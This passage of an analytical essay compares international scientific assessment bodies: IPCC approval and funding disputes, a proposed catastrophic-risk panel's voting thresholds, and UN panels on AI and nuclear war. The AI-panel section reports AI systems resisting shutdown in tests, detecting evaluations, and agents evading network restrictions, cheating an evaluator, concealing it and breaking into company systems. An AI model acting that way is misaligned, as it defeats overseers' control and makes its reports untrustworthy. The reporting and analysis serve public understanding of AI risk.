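In 2007, for example, Austria rejected a sentence about how much electricity nuclear power could supply by 2030. The IPCC printed the sentence with a footnote saying that Austria could not agree with it. In 2018 Saudi Arabia recorded its "substantial disagreement" with references to national climate pledges in the report on 1.5°C of warming, and the United States declared that its approval did not mean it endorsed the findings. A single delegation can hold up a line for hours while the others look for wording it will accept,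 but it can't always remove the line.

### What government approval achieves

Governments take the reports seriously in large part because they have approved them. *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) attributes the reports' weight to the hundreds of international experts who write them and to the approval of every member state. If a negotiator disputes a finding at a climate conference, others can point out that her own government agreed to it. A government can still distance itself from a text it has approved, as the American statement of 2018 shows, but it has to do so openly.

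Few researchers have been able to watch the IPCC's approval sessions, but the drafts are available for comparison. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) found that government review and approval usually made the summaries longer, by 17% to 53% in the assessments studied. The text got shorter where delegates failed to agree on a politically very sensitive subject. In the one summary that the researchers followed from start to finish, the IPCC authors made most of the changes before the final session.

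These results don't support the popular belief that diplomats delete scientific findings in late-night sessions, but they don't rule out political influence. Added qualifications can make a sentence longer, and authors who know that governments will vote may soften a draft in advance. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* concludes from an observer's account of the 2023 session that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia all weakened the message. IISD observed that no single delegation dominated the same session. Both can be true if several governments each weakened the lines they cared about.

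The IPCC's summaries have become more definite. In 1995 it wrote that the balance of evidence "suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". In its sixth assessment, a quarter of a century later, it called human influence on warming "unequivocal". The evidence improved a great deal in between, so the early caution may have been justified. But Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues warned in 2007 that seeking consensus can leave out extreme outcomes that policymakers need to know about.

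Government approval does little to catch errors in the chapters. In 2007 a paragraph in a 938-page IPCC volume gave a poorly supported date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers. The IPCC expressed regret in January 2010, and after an outside review it adopted a procedure for correcting mistakes and a policy on conflicts of interest. No government had debated the passage that damaged the IPCC's reputation, which suggests that expert review of the chapters deserves at least as much attention as the final approval session.

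It is harder to say how far the reports have changed policy. Skea notes that the UN climate convention followed the first assessment, the Kyoto Protocol the second and the Paris Agreement the fifth, but this sequence doesn't prove that the reports caused the agreements. The link is clearest for the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C goal, which drew on IPCC findings. Governments then asked the IPCC for a special report on that goal. But the UN Environment Programme keeps warning that emissions are not falling fast enough. The IPCC seems to have helped governments agree about the problem much more than about who should do what.

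### The dispute over dates and money

Since 2024, the IPCC's members have tried and failed six times to agree on when to publish the three main reports of the current cycle. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, says they used to settle such schedules in minutes.

European states, small islands and many of the poorest countries want all three reports before governments review progress under the Paris Agreement in November 2028. In October 2026, Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and five other states wanted the second and third reports to appear in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). Supporters of a slower schedule, including Kenya, argue that scientists in poorer countries need more time to publish research and to fit unpaid work around their jobs. Critics suspect oil producers of stalling,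 which Russia denies.

Both sides have a point, since rushed reports would favour researchers in rich institutions and reports that miss the 2028 review would be less useful. But the practical difference is small. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four possible dates for the last of the three reports, ranging from September 2028 to July 2029. Governments have argued over this ten-month range for nearly three years. In December 2026 they agreed on a budget for 2027 but postponed the decision on dates to a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo* (2026).

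The IPCC is cheap for its size. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* puts its yearly budget at about $9 million, all from voluntary contributions. Most of the money helps people from developing countries attend meetings. In 2025 the IPCC spent 6.9 million Swiss francs but received only 3.8 million, so its reserves fell from 17.8 million to 14.7 million (IPCC, 2026). By mid-2026 governments had paid just 19% of that year's budget, according to the Pacific news service PINA (2026). The United States, the largest funder, had left in January.

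At the 2025 rate of loss, the IPCC's reserves would last nearly five years. Skea expects to have enough money to finish the reports planned through 2029, except in the worst case. But the busiest part of the cycle is still to come, and IISD's *Amid financial pressures IPCC unable to find common ground on AR7 timeline* (2026) quotes a warning that the fund could soon run out without more money or spending cuts. A new panel that relied on voluntary contributions would face the same danger and would not have the IPCC's savings to draw on.

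### The proposal of 2023

The economist Daniel Bressler and the technology policy researcher Jeff Alstott presented their plan for an international panel at a Stanford conference on existential risks. In *The International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)* (2023), they define global catastrophic risks as ones that could cause a global collapse of civilisation or human extinction. This is stricter than the usual threshold, the death of 10% of the world's population. They exclude the Black Death, which by their figures killed about 13%, because civilisation did not collapse worldwide.

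The General Assembly would create the panel by resolution as one of its subsidiary organs, which requires no treaty. Bressler and Alstott consider this achievable because most resolutions pass without a vote and the IPCC cost only about $4.5 million a year at the time. The IPCC's budget is now about twice that. The IPCC is also an imperfect precedent, because two existing UN agencies created it and have supported it ever since, while the Assembly endorsed it.

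Each participating country would send one delegate to a Delegates Assembly. The delegates would act as both political and scientific representatives. They would hold a large meeting every five years and shorter ones every year, and vote remotely in between. They would elect an Executive Board of a chair and three vice-chairs from different disciplines. At least one vice-chair would come from a developed economy and at least one from a developing economy.

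The Executive Board would propose working groups for the delegates to approve. Bressler and Alstott give two examples. One would assess specific dangers, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics, AI, asteroids and supervolcanoes. The other would study questions common to all of them, such as how to forecast rare events, how failures spread between systems and how states can cooperate. It would also search for dangers nobody has yet identified. The second group is the most original part of the plan, since no existing agency has that job.

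Each working group would have an elected board of five and between five and ten permanent staff. The developed countries on the board would pay for the staff. Developing countries would hold at least two of the five seats, leaving two or three countries to pay. If one withdrew, the group could lose a third or half of its staff.

The working group's board would appoint two people to lead each report's task force of volunteers. In the group on specific dangers, one leader would be a natural scientist or engineer and the other a social scientist. One would come from a developed economy and the other from a developing one. A report on nuclear war might pair an atmospheric physicist from India with a political scientist from Norway. Every report on a specific danger would follow the same outline, covering the danger's causes, its direct and indirect harm, its timing and likelihood, and ways to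 reduce it.

The task force would have about a year to write a first draft. A review monitor, whom the authors would not choose, would then select outside experts, pass on their comments anonymously and make sure the authors answered them. After several months of review, the authors would write a second draft and two summaries, one technical and one for policymakers. The experts would check the new material, and the delegates would have two months to comment.

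The summary for policymakers would contain recommendations, which the IPCC's rules do not allow. At the second draft, delegates would vote yes or no on each recommendation, and the authors would learn the result. If 68% voted for a proposal to enlarge food reserves, for example, the authors could try to find out what the other delegates disliked. Before the final vote, the team leaders would decide which recommendations to keep.

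Every five years each working group would also combine its reports into a general summary. Its board would start writing after three years, and delegates would vote in the fourth. A report that appeared in the last year of the cycle would miss that cycle's summary, and a five-year wait for the next one would be too long, particularly for AI.

### How seven states could block a report

At the final vote, 90% of delegates would have to endorse the main findings as a whole, each section of the technical summary and each line of the summary for policymakers. If all 193 UN members took part, 174 would have to vote yes, so it would take 20 objections to remove a line from the summary for policymakers.

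The same threshold would apply earlier, when the delegates decide whether the panel may write a report on a given subject at all. They would have a month to vote, and late votes would not count for or against. The number of states that can stop a report would therefore depend on how many answer in time. Rounding down the division, it is

blocking votes = (votes cast ÷ 10) + 1.

| States that vote | Must approve | Can block |
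|---|---|---|
| 193 | 174 | 20 |
| 150 | 135 | 16 |
| 100 | 90 | 11 |
| 60 | 54 | 7 |
| 30 | 27 | 4 |

If only 60 states replied, seven of them could block a report on engineered pandemics, even if most of the others had meant to support it. Determined opponents would reply on time, while small foreign ministries with only a few people to cover the whole UN would be the most likely to miss the deadline. It would help to require a minimum number of votes, and also a minimum number of objections, say 20, to reject a subject.

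Bressler and Alstott do not say whether the rule on late votes also applies to the finished text. If it doesn't, failing to reply has the same effect as voting no, and 20 absences would be enough to defeat a line that nobody opposed. If it does, a few organised states could remove lines whenever turnout was low. The panel would have to settle this before its first vote.

The dispute over the IPCC's schedule shows the difference a 90% rule could make. About a dozen countries opposed the faster timetable in August 2024, according to Business Standard's *IPCC gathers in China to draft outlines of seventh assessment report*. Under a 90% rule, a dozen opponents would have needed eight allies to block the timetable if all 193 states had voted, but could have blocked it alone if fewer than 120 had.

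Under consensus, one objection can hold up a line, although the other delegates may overcome it with new wording or a footnote. The 90% rule is a real improvement because it lets the other states overrule an isolated one. But a remote yes-or-no vote leaves no room for negotiation, so a line could fail over one badly chosen word that delegates in the same room would have quickly changed. Bressler and Alstott provide for discussion of the five-year summaries at the annual meeting, but not of the individual reports.

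### Would it report what experts think?

Bressler and Alstott contrast the "consensus-seeking" IPCC with their panel, which would report where experts agree, where they disagree and how uncertain they are, and would highlight unlikely but extreme outcomes. The contrast is smaller than they suggest, because the IPCC's authors must also describe competing views that have significant scientific support. In both bodies, the difficulty comes when governments vote on how to summarise those views.

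A panel that needs near-unanimous approval from governments can still report disagreement among specialists, because governments can approve such a statement without taking a side. A delegate who thinks AI is harmless could accept the statement that specialists' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 range from almost zero to above 10%. Approval becomes harder when a government dislikes one end of the range.

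Suppose a draft summary on nuclear war had three lines, stating that smoke from burning cities would damage harvests, that estimates of the damage varied widely, and that more than five billion people would die in the worst published case. If 25 states rejected only the third line, the summary would still be accurate, but it wouldn't tell readers how bad the worst case was. The chapters would still contain the figure, but few ministers read them. The rare extremes that Bressler and Alstott want to report are the lines most at risk of being cut in this way.

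If fewer than 90 states voted, the nine with nuclear weapons could remove any line that they all disliked. They are rivals and seldom agree, but they might well unite against a sentence calling nuclear deterrence unreliable. With all 193 states voting, they would need 11 allies, which would not be hard to find, since NATO alone has 32 members. But if the nuclear states did approve a text on famine after a nuclear war, it would carry a weight that no academic study has. So there is a case for asking them to approve such texts, provided that they can't delete the findings by refusing.

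Requiring a 90% majority would hinder recommendations more than findings. Such a majority could probably support more telescopes to look for asteroids, but it is hard to imagine one supporting a limit on nuclear arsenals or on the training of powerful AI systems. The panel would then publish its firmest advice on the least controversial dangers, and a reader might conclude that these mattered most. A government that feared a recommendation would also have a reason to weaken the findings behind it.

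The plan also depends on finding enough volunteers. Bressler and Alstott list eight possible reports on specific dangers and eight on common questions. With 15 authors each, these would require 240 people per cycle, plus reviewers. IPCC authors do hundreds of hours of unpaid work, but climate science is a large field with many publicly funded researchers. Existential risk research is much smaller and concentrated in two countries, so a rule that half the leaders must come from developing economies would require the panel to recruit well outside the field. This would benefit the panel but take time. Employers may also restrict what specialists in nuclear planning or the most advanced AI can write.

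The work would probably take roughly two years, about as long as an IPCC special report: a month for the vote on the subject, a year of writing, several months of review, a second draft, two months for governments and the final vote. That would matter little for a report on supervolcanoes, but some of the evidence in a report on AI would be out of date before the final vote.

The panel could avoid the worst of these problems and still have governments as members. The authors could keep control of the findings, with governments voting only on recommendations. If governments did vote on a summary, the panel could print any line that failed to pass, with the tally and the objectors' reasons. Readers would then see that 85% of states accepted the estimate of five billion deaths, and which states did not. Some governments would refuse to join on these terms, and whether enough would take part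 depends more on politics than on the panel's design.

### Would it make these risks more divisive?

Bressler (2024) posted a version of the plan on the Effective Altruism Forum as *The Intergovernmental Panel On Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)*. A commenter asked whether a panel modelled on the IPCC would make these risks as politically divisive as climate change. He argued that the IPCC did most of its work when governments were keen to cooperate, and still did not change climate policy much. With great powers competing and populists hostile to international institutions, he suggested, an appeal to the world's experts might now achieve even less.

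Bressler replied that the IPCC had reduced the division over climate change, not caused it, by establishing basic facts that opponents of climate policy found hard to dispute. He had often heard such opponents stress that they accepted the IPCC's main findings, to avoid seeming unreasonable. He also thought national assessments could exist alongside an international one, as they do in the United States, where some of the same scientists work on both. He conceded that a panel needing the agreement of many governments would probably reach more cautious findings than a single country would.

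The reader replied that Bressler had misunderstood him, and that he was worried about what the IPCC stands for, regardless of its actions. He argued that a politician who wants to attack foreign elites can point to an international panel, and that if difficult measures such as slowing AI progress need broad public support, linking them to such a panel could lose votes. Bressler agreed that the IPCC had become a target, but thought that people would have worked just as hard to divide the public over climate change without it.

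Bressler then pointed to the panel on biodiversity, IPBES, which governments founded in 2012 on a similar model and which, to his knowledge, nobody had credibly accused of dividing opinion. The reader objected that almost nobody in the United States treats biodiversity as a national political issue. This objection is convincing, because the record of a panel on an uncontroversial subject can't show what would happen to a panel on AI or pandemics.

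Neither could prove his main point, because nobody can observe climate politics without the IPCC. Since their exchange, the United States has left the IPCC and its members have accused each other of politicising its work. These events fit the reader's description of a target, but they also fit Bressler's view that the conflict comes from the underlying interests, since oil exporters would have reason to resist emission cuts whether or not a panel existed.

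The risk of division also differs from one hazard to another, which neither of them discussed. Few voters have strong feelings about supervolcanoes, but nuclear weapons and pandemics already divide people. If one panel covered all of them, a dispute over the most divisive hazard could hold up work on the others, for example if a quarrel about nuclear war delayed the whole budget. The IPCC came close to this in October 2026, when a dispute over the schedule ended its meeting without a budget for the following year. Separate budgets for each working group would offer some protection.

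Another reader asked whether PhD researchers could take part in the working groups. Bressler answered that the panel was only a proposal and that he knew of nobody working to implement it. No government or organisation appears to have taken it up since.

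## What do scientific panels on a single risk show?

No government has taken up the plan for a panel on all catastrophic risks, but since December 2024 the UN General Assembly has created scientific panels on two of the dangers it would cover, nuclear war and AI. Experts serve on both in a personal capacity, and governments don't approve the panels' reports. Neither panel has finished a full report, but their first months show how an independent panel differs from the IPCC.

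### From an advisory body to a UN panel on AI

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, set up a High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in October 2023. Fudan University, citing UN figures, reports that as many as 118 countries had taken no part in any influential international process on AI. In September 2024 the advisory body recommended remedying this with a scientific panel within the UN and a regular dialogue between governments. Member states accepted both that month in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology.

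Settling the details took almost another year. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who had led research for the advisory body, calls them arduous in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*. The General Assembly created the panel by resolution, without a vote, on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations.

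The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. It publishes a yearly report, presents it at the new dialogue between governments, and issues shorter thematic briefs whenever it sees a need. Like the IPCC, it may inform policy but not prescribe it. Its mandate covers only non-military uses, so it can't examine AI in nuclear command systems, the subject of Pugwash's workshop in Rome.

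More than 2,600 people applied to join. Guterres proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. The rules exclude UN staff and allow no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation. China, Germany and the United States each have two, and 34 other countries have one.

The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States called the panel an overreach by the UN. China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour. If the appointments had required consensus, the United States could have held them up for months, as a few states have done with the IPCC's schedule. But 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote at all, so the result is weak evidence of how much most governments care about the panel's work.

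In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes how it protects its independence. Each member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. A UN office coordinates the secretariat, but the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on substance. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, have contributed money or other support. The panel therefore depends on a few voluntary donors, as the IPCC does, though none has a say in its findings.

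### What the panel found about loss of control

The members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. They left wider consultation with outside experts until after publication. In its press release, the panel promises a comprehensive report in 2027. The next dialogue between governments is due in New York in May of that year, according to Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*.

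The preliminary report covers subjects from farming to child safety, but its summary gives loss of control a prominent place. The panel found that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being switched off. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, which makes reassuring test results harder to trust. The panel concluded that the gap between what AI can do and how well people manage its risks may lead to catastrophic outcomes.

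Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the UN's AI panel with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that it had deliberately been cautious. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), members required broad scientific consensus before they included a finding. Such a rule can exclude unlikely but extreme outcomes, on which experts seldom agree. The panel still addressed catastrophe, because its members could agree that nobody can rule it out. According to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This is worth knowing, but it doesn't indicate how likely a catastrophe is, because it would be true whether the chance was one in ten or one in a million.

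The panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September, dealt with a real incident involving AI agents, which can plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests evaded network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* adds that no human directed the individual steps. According to Legit.ng, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

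In passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the members distinguish two kinds of failure. A system that gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge usually improves as it becomes more capable, but one that consistently pursues a goal that conflicts with its user's intentions may become more dangerous, because it can plan better to reach that goal. The agents at OpenAI broke into other computers while trying to do something trivial, which was to cheat on a test.

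In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the accompanying press release, Bengio explains that people could lose control of an AI system if it has a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and surroundings that let it do so. The goal and the ability make up the hazard, and the surroundings are the vulnerability. Common Dreams quotes the panel as finding failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, so the vulnerability in this case was considerable. Better security would have reduced the damage, but the panel worries more that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do.

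The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This definition could cover both a company that needs a weekend to shut down its agents and a world in which nobody could ever shut them down. Only the second would be an existential catastrophe, and the first could lead to it only if the systems spread, resisted removal and gained control of things that people depend on. The members separated what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do. They gave no probability or date for severe loss of control, but they refused to treat their uncertainty as evidence of safety.

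### Precaution and the language of apocalypse

The panel also said that governments need not wait for scientists to understand such incidents fully before they strengthen protection, according to *联合国：不必等风险完全厘清，各国应提前管控AI智能体* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The members described loss of control as the kind of risk the precautionary principle is meant for, because the harm could be catastrophic and irreversible while its probability is unknown. Under this principle, which states adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage.

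It is debatable whether a body with a non-prescriptive mandate should write this. The panel says the brief makes no recommendations and only reviews options from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. But telling governments they needn't wait is close to advice. Governments also can't work out from the principle how much to spend or which research to restrict, and one that values the benefits of AI highly might weigh the same uncertainty differently. Delegates in an IPCC approval session would very probably have contested the sentence. The panel could publish it because nobody had to approve it. The United States may see it as support for its complaint about overreach.

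On the day the brief appeared, three panel members warned against apocalyptic language. Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, had recently said that developers believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa complained that people treat AI risk as either the end of everything or nothing at all. Bengio asked for what scientists know to be kept separate from what they can plausibly extrapolate but still disagree about.

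They spoke for themselves, not for the panel, and Barral works for a company with a stake in the answer. Their advice on tone is sensible, since a body that exaggerated would soon lose credibility, but it has no bearing on whether Coxon is wrong. The panel's publications give ministers no estimate of how likely Coxon's scenario is. The panel could publish the range of specialists' estimates without endorsing any, which would fit Bengio's own call for a rational discussion that includes the uncertainty.

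Fournier-Tombs recommends a systematic approach that the panel can repeat each year, because otherwise nobody can tell whether anything has changed or whether policies are working. She suggests starting with a global assessment and later adding national ones, written by an outside observatory or by governments. National reports would contain local knowledge but vary in quality. Most governments would have little to report on loss of control, since companies in two countries develop nearly all the leading systems.

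### The report that began outside the UN

The UN panel's forerunner was a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, led by Bengio. Governments commissioned it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Britain, in November 2023. An interim version came out six months later. The first full *International AI Safety Report*, by 96 experts, followed on 29 January 2025, in time for the next large summit, in Paris. A shorter update on new capabilities appeared that October, because AI was changing too quickly for a yearly report.

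More than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition, published in February 2026. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, each nominated a representative to its advisory panel. The representatives can comment on the text, but the independent experts have full discretion over it (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). *TIME* reported that the United States declined to back this edition, although it had supported the first.

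Experts therefore have the final say in both AI bodies, which differ mainly in scope and backing. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on general-purpose AI, its risks and ways of making it safer, so their report has more room for extreme outcomes than one that must also cover schools and hospitals. The UN panel has members from all regions and a mandate from the General Assembly, so governments in Africa or Latin America have more reason to regard its work as their own.

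Before the UN panel existed, Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues argued for two separate assessments in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. They argued that a single process would struggle to be scientifically rigorous, fast and politically legitimate all at once. They proposed that the UN lead a broad and inclusive assessment while independent scientists continued a narrower report on the most advanced systems. Their reasoning helps to explain why there are two bodies.

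The record supports only part of this argument. Starting a report outside the UN was much quicker. The experts had an interim version ready within six months of Bletchley Park, whereas the UN took 22 months just to get from its advisory body to the resolution. Once the UN panel had members, though, it worked fast, producing its first report about four months after it first met and its brief on the OpenAI incident about two months after the company disclosed the breach. The IPCC needs more than two years for a special report. Its slowness seems to come largely from scoping, several rounds of review and government approval, so a body inside the UN can avoid much of it. But the UN panel saved some time by postponing outside consultation, which it can't do for every report.

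Having two tracks also offers some insurance, because one could continue if a large donor or a powerful state turned against the other. They are less useful as a check on each other, because Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other. He is among the most cited scientists in the field and an obvious choice for both, but agreement between the two reports would be stronger confirmation if they had different chairs.

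In the second paper, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) tried to combine rigour and legitimacy in one institution, drawing on experience with nuclear proliferation, civil aviation and climate change. They proposed a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government, four specialised working groups, and a council of 40 states. The working groups would report twice a year and whenever something urgent came up. The council could add dissenting footnotes to the yearly report and change its wording, with each amendment needing a two-thirds majority. It could approve the whole report by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority.

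If all 40 states voted, the two-thirds rule would require 27 of them to agree to change a sentence. Under the 90% rule that Bressler and Alstott proposed for a panel on all catastrophic risks, five of the 40 could delete one. Alarming findings would be much safer under the two-thirds rule because the scientists' wording stands when states can't agree, whereas under the 90% rule it is removed. The two-thirds rule is weakest at the final vote, when 14 states could refuse to approve the report. They would have less to gain from this, though, because under Morse and colleagues' proposal the working groups' drafts would already be public.

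The General Assembly adopted the open nominations and the list drawn up by the Secretary-General, but it did not create a council of states with power over the text. It also allowed people from industry to be members. Barral, for example, knows systems that outsiders can't inspect, but her employer would benefit from mild findings on its products. Morse and colleagues would have allowed up to three such specialists in each working group and none on the main committee, which seems a better compromise.

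The General Assembly made the process faster and protected the findings by leaving out the council. But this also means that no government has agreed to the findings, whereas governments do agree to the IPCC's summaries, so anyone can dismiss the AI panel's report as the opinion of 40 individuals. It is still unknown whether governments will heed it anyway. Their first dialogue took place in Geneva a week after the preliminary report came out, which was too soon for a considered response.

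### Nuclear winter in the 1980s

Scientists worked out the idea of nuclear winter without a request from any government. Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out in 1982 that smoke from burning cities and forests could darken the sky. The following year Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that temperatures inland might fall far below freezing, even in summer. Their simple model left out much of the oceans' moderating effect. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more detailed model and found much milder cooling, which they compared to autumn.

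Meanwhile, the International Council of Scientific Unions, a predecessor of today's International Science Council, was running a large international study through SCOPE, its committee on environmental problems. About 300 scientists from more than 30 countries took part, including Americans and Soviets. They published two volumes, beginning in 1985, one on the atmosphere and the other on ecosystems and farming. They concluded that hunger could kill more people than the explosions, many of them in countries that no weapon had hit. This finding was less sensitive to the dispute over temperature, because a few degrees of cooling in the growing season can ruin a harvest.

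The last of these assessments came from the UN. At the General Assembly's request, a group of experts prepared a report on the climatic and other global effects of nuclear war, which the Secretary-General published in 1988. The report relied heavily on SCOPE's work and confirmed its main conclusions.

Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that the scientists' models had encouraged him to act on nuclear weapons. Like the claims made for Pugwash, this is a recollection from long after the event by someone who had other reasons to disarm, including saving money, though it does come from the person who took the decisions. After the Cold War ended, interest faded and the UN commissioned no comparable study for 36 years, although researchers began publishing results from much better climate models in 2007.

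### The UN panel on the effects of nuclear war

Ireland and New Zealand led the effort to restart this work. In December 2024 the General Assembly created an independent scientific panel of 21 members to examine the physical effects and social consequences of a nuclear war. It covers local, regional and worldwide effects, from the first days to the following decades. The Secretary-General appointed the members in July 2025, from different disciplines and regions, and they were due to first meet that September. The panel is a one-off commission, due to report in 2027, when its mandate ends.

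The General Assembly's committee on disarmament backed the panel in November 2024 by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions. France, Russia and Britain voted against it, China voted for it, and most of the other nuclear-armed states, including the United States, abstained. Britain argued that the devastating consequences of nuclear war were already well known.

Scientists still disagree about details of a nuclear war's effects that a government would need for planning, most of all about soot. Alan Robock and other climate scientists estimate that even a war between India and Pakistan could put enough soot into the stratosphere to damage harvests worldwide. Researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled such a war in 2018 and found that much less soot would reach the stratosphere. Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos researchers had assumed too little fuel in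 the burning city. The effect on harvests depends on how much there is to burn, whether the fires merge into a firestorm and how high the smoke rises. A panel could show which assumptions produce which result.

Three permanent members of the Security Council opposed the panel but could not block it, because no state has a veto in the General Assembly. Their opposition may still limit what the panel can learn. Its members can use published research on climate and farming, but targeting plans are secret, and the states that hold them have little reason to help with a study they opposed. The panel could therefore model several kinds of war, from a few dozen weapons to several thousand, without claiming to know which is most realistic.

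The mandate also leaves out how likely a war is. That probably made the panel easier to accept, since estimating the likelihood would involve judging particular governments. The 2027 report will therefore describe how bad the consequences could be, but readers will need other sources on likelihood to compare the danger with that of a pandemic or AI.

### The IPCC and the worst climates

A panel can also exist for decades and still pay little attention to the extremes of its own subject. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and ten colleagues noted that researchers had studied the effects of warming above 3°C too little relative to its likelihood, and asked the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change. The report would cover mass extinctions, how warming could kill large numbers of people, and whether it could set off wars, financial crises and political collapse. It would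 then combine these in a single assessment.

Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that climate research was already too pessimistic in one respect. Many studies use a scenario with very high emissions, which the three consider implausible because it assumes a huge expansion of coal. Kemp and colleagues answered that extreme outcomes don't require extreme emissions, since the climate may react more strongly than expected and a fragile society may collapse under moderate warming. Both sides have a point, because they address different parts of the problem. There is plenty of research on how very high emissions would affect temperatures, but little on how any given temperature could cause states or food systems to break down.

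Governments have at most partly met the request. In January 2024 the IPCC's members decided to produce only one special report in the current cycle, on cities. The outlines they agreed a year later include a chapter on abrupt changes, tipping points and unlikely events with severe effects, but it is in the volume on physical science. That chapter can cover the collapse of ice sheets, but readers would have to combine material from several volumes to trace how drought could lead, through a chain of failures, to war.

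Government approval can't be the whole explanation. In 2021 delegates approved a sentence, labelled as low confidence, stating that a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. Delegates can therefore approve extreme results when published studies support them and the uncertainty is explicit. There are few such studies of social collapse, and the IPCC can't fill the gap itself because it only reviews published work. But a request from governments for a special report might give researchers a reason to do the missing work in time, as the request for the one on 1.5°C did.

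### The proposed panel on pandemics

In October 2020, 22 experts at a workshop organised by IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, proposed a high-level council of governments on pandemic prevention. It would give decision-makers the best available science, predict where new diseases were likely to emerge, assess the economic costs and identify gaps in research. It could also help states agree on targets. IPBES governments do not approve workshop reports, so the proposal came only from the experts.

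States have not created the council. Four international agencies set up a smaller body in 2021, the One Health High-Level Expert Panel, to advise them on diseases that pass between animals and people. The pandemic agreement that WHO members adopted in May 2025 does not include an assessment panel modelled on the IPCC. One reason may be that the WHO already has expert committees and emergency powers, so supporters of a new council would have to show what it could add.

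Engineered pandemics might warrant a panel, but the 2020 proposal doesn't cover them well. Its experts focused on viruses that jump from wildlife to people, and on the farming, trade and habitat destruction that make this more likely. A designed pathogen could be deadlier than anything in nature, and assessing the risk would require different knowledge, including what laboratories can make, who might want to use it and how AI makes it easier to build. The panel would also have to decide what not to publish, which climate scientists and astronomers rarely have to do.

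### What the comparison supports

The IPCC is in the table as the established alternative, along with SCOPE as the nearest thing to an assessment by scientists alone.

| Body | Who created it | Who chooses the experts | Who approves the text | Speed | Extreme cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel on AI | General Assembly, 2025 | Secretary-General proposes, Assembly appoints | The panel | First report in about four months, brief in two | Discusses severe loss of control, gives no probability |
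| International AI Safety Report | Governments at the 2023 summit | Chair and organisers | The experts | Yearly, with updates | Part of its core subject |
| SCOPE study of nuclear war | International scientific unions | Scientists | The scientists | About three years | Main subject, consequences only |
| UN panel on nuclear war | General Assembly, 2024 | Secretary-General | The panel | Due in 2027 | Main subject, consequences only |
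| IPCC | Two UN agencies, 1988 | Committees elected by governments, from nominations | Governments approve the summary | Five to seven years; special reports about two | Included where published research exists |
| Pandemic council | Proposed in 2020 | Not settled | Not settled | None yet | Natural outbreaks more than engineered ones |

States seem willing to let independent scientists write about extreme dangers if they have some say in who the scientists are and don't have to answer for the text. The General Assembly created both of its panels on these terms within nine months, despite opposition from several of the most powerful governments. The proposal for a panel whose members are states has a worse record. But this shows only that panels of independent scientists can be set up, and there is much less evidence that governments act on their findings than on the IPCC's.

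The nuclear studies of the 1980s were good science, and the SCOPE volumes involved hundreds of people, but the studies went out of date because no organisation was responsible for updating them. The new nuclear panel's work will also have no one to update it after 2027 unless the General Assembly renews the panel's mandate. The AI panel can revise its views every year, which is one of the best arguments for a standing body, even where the subject changes more slowly.

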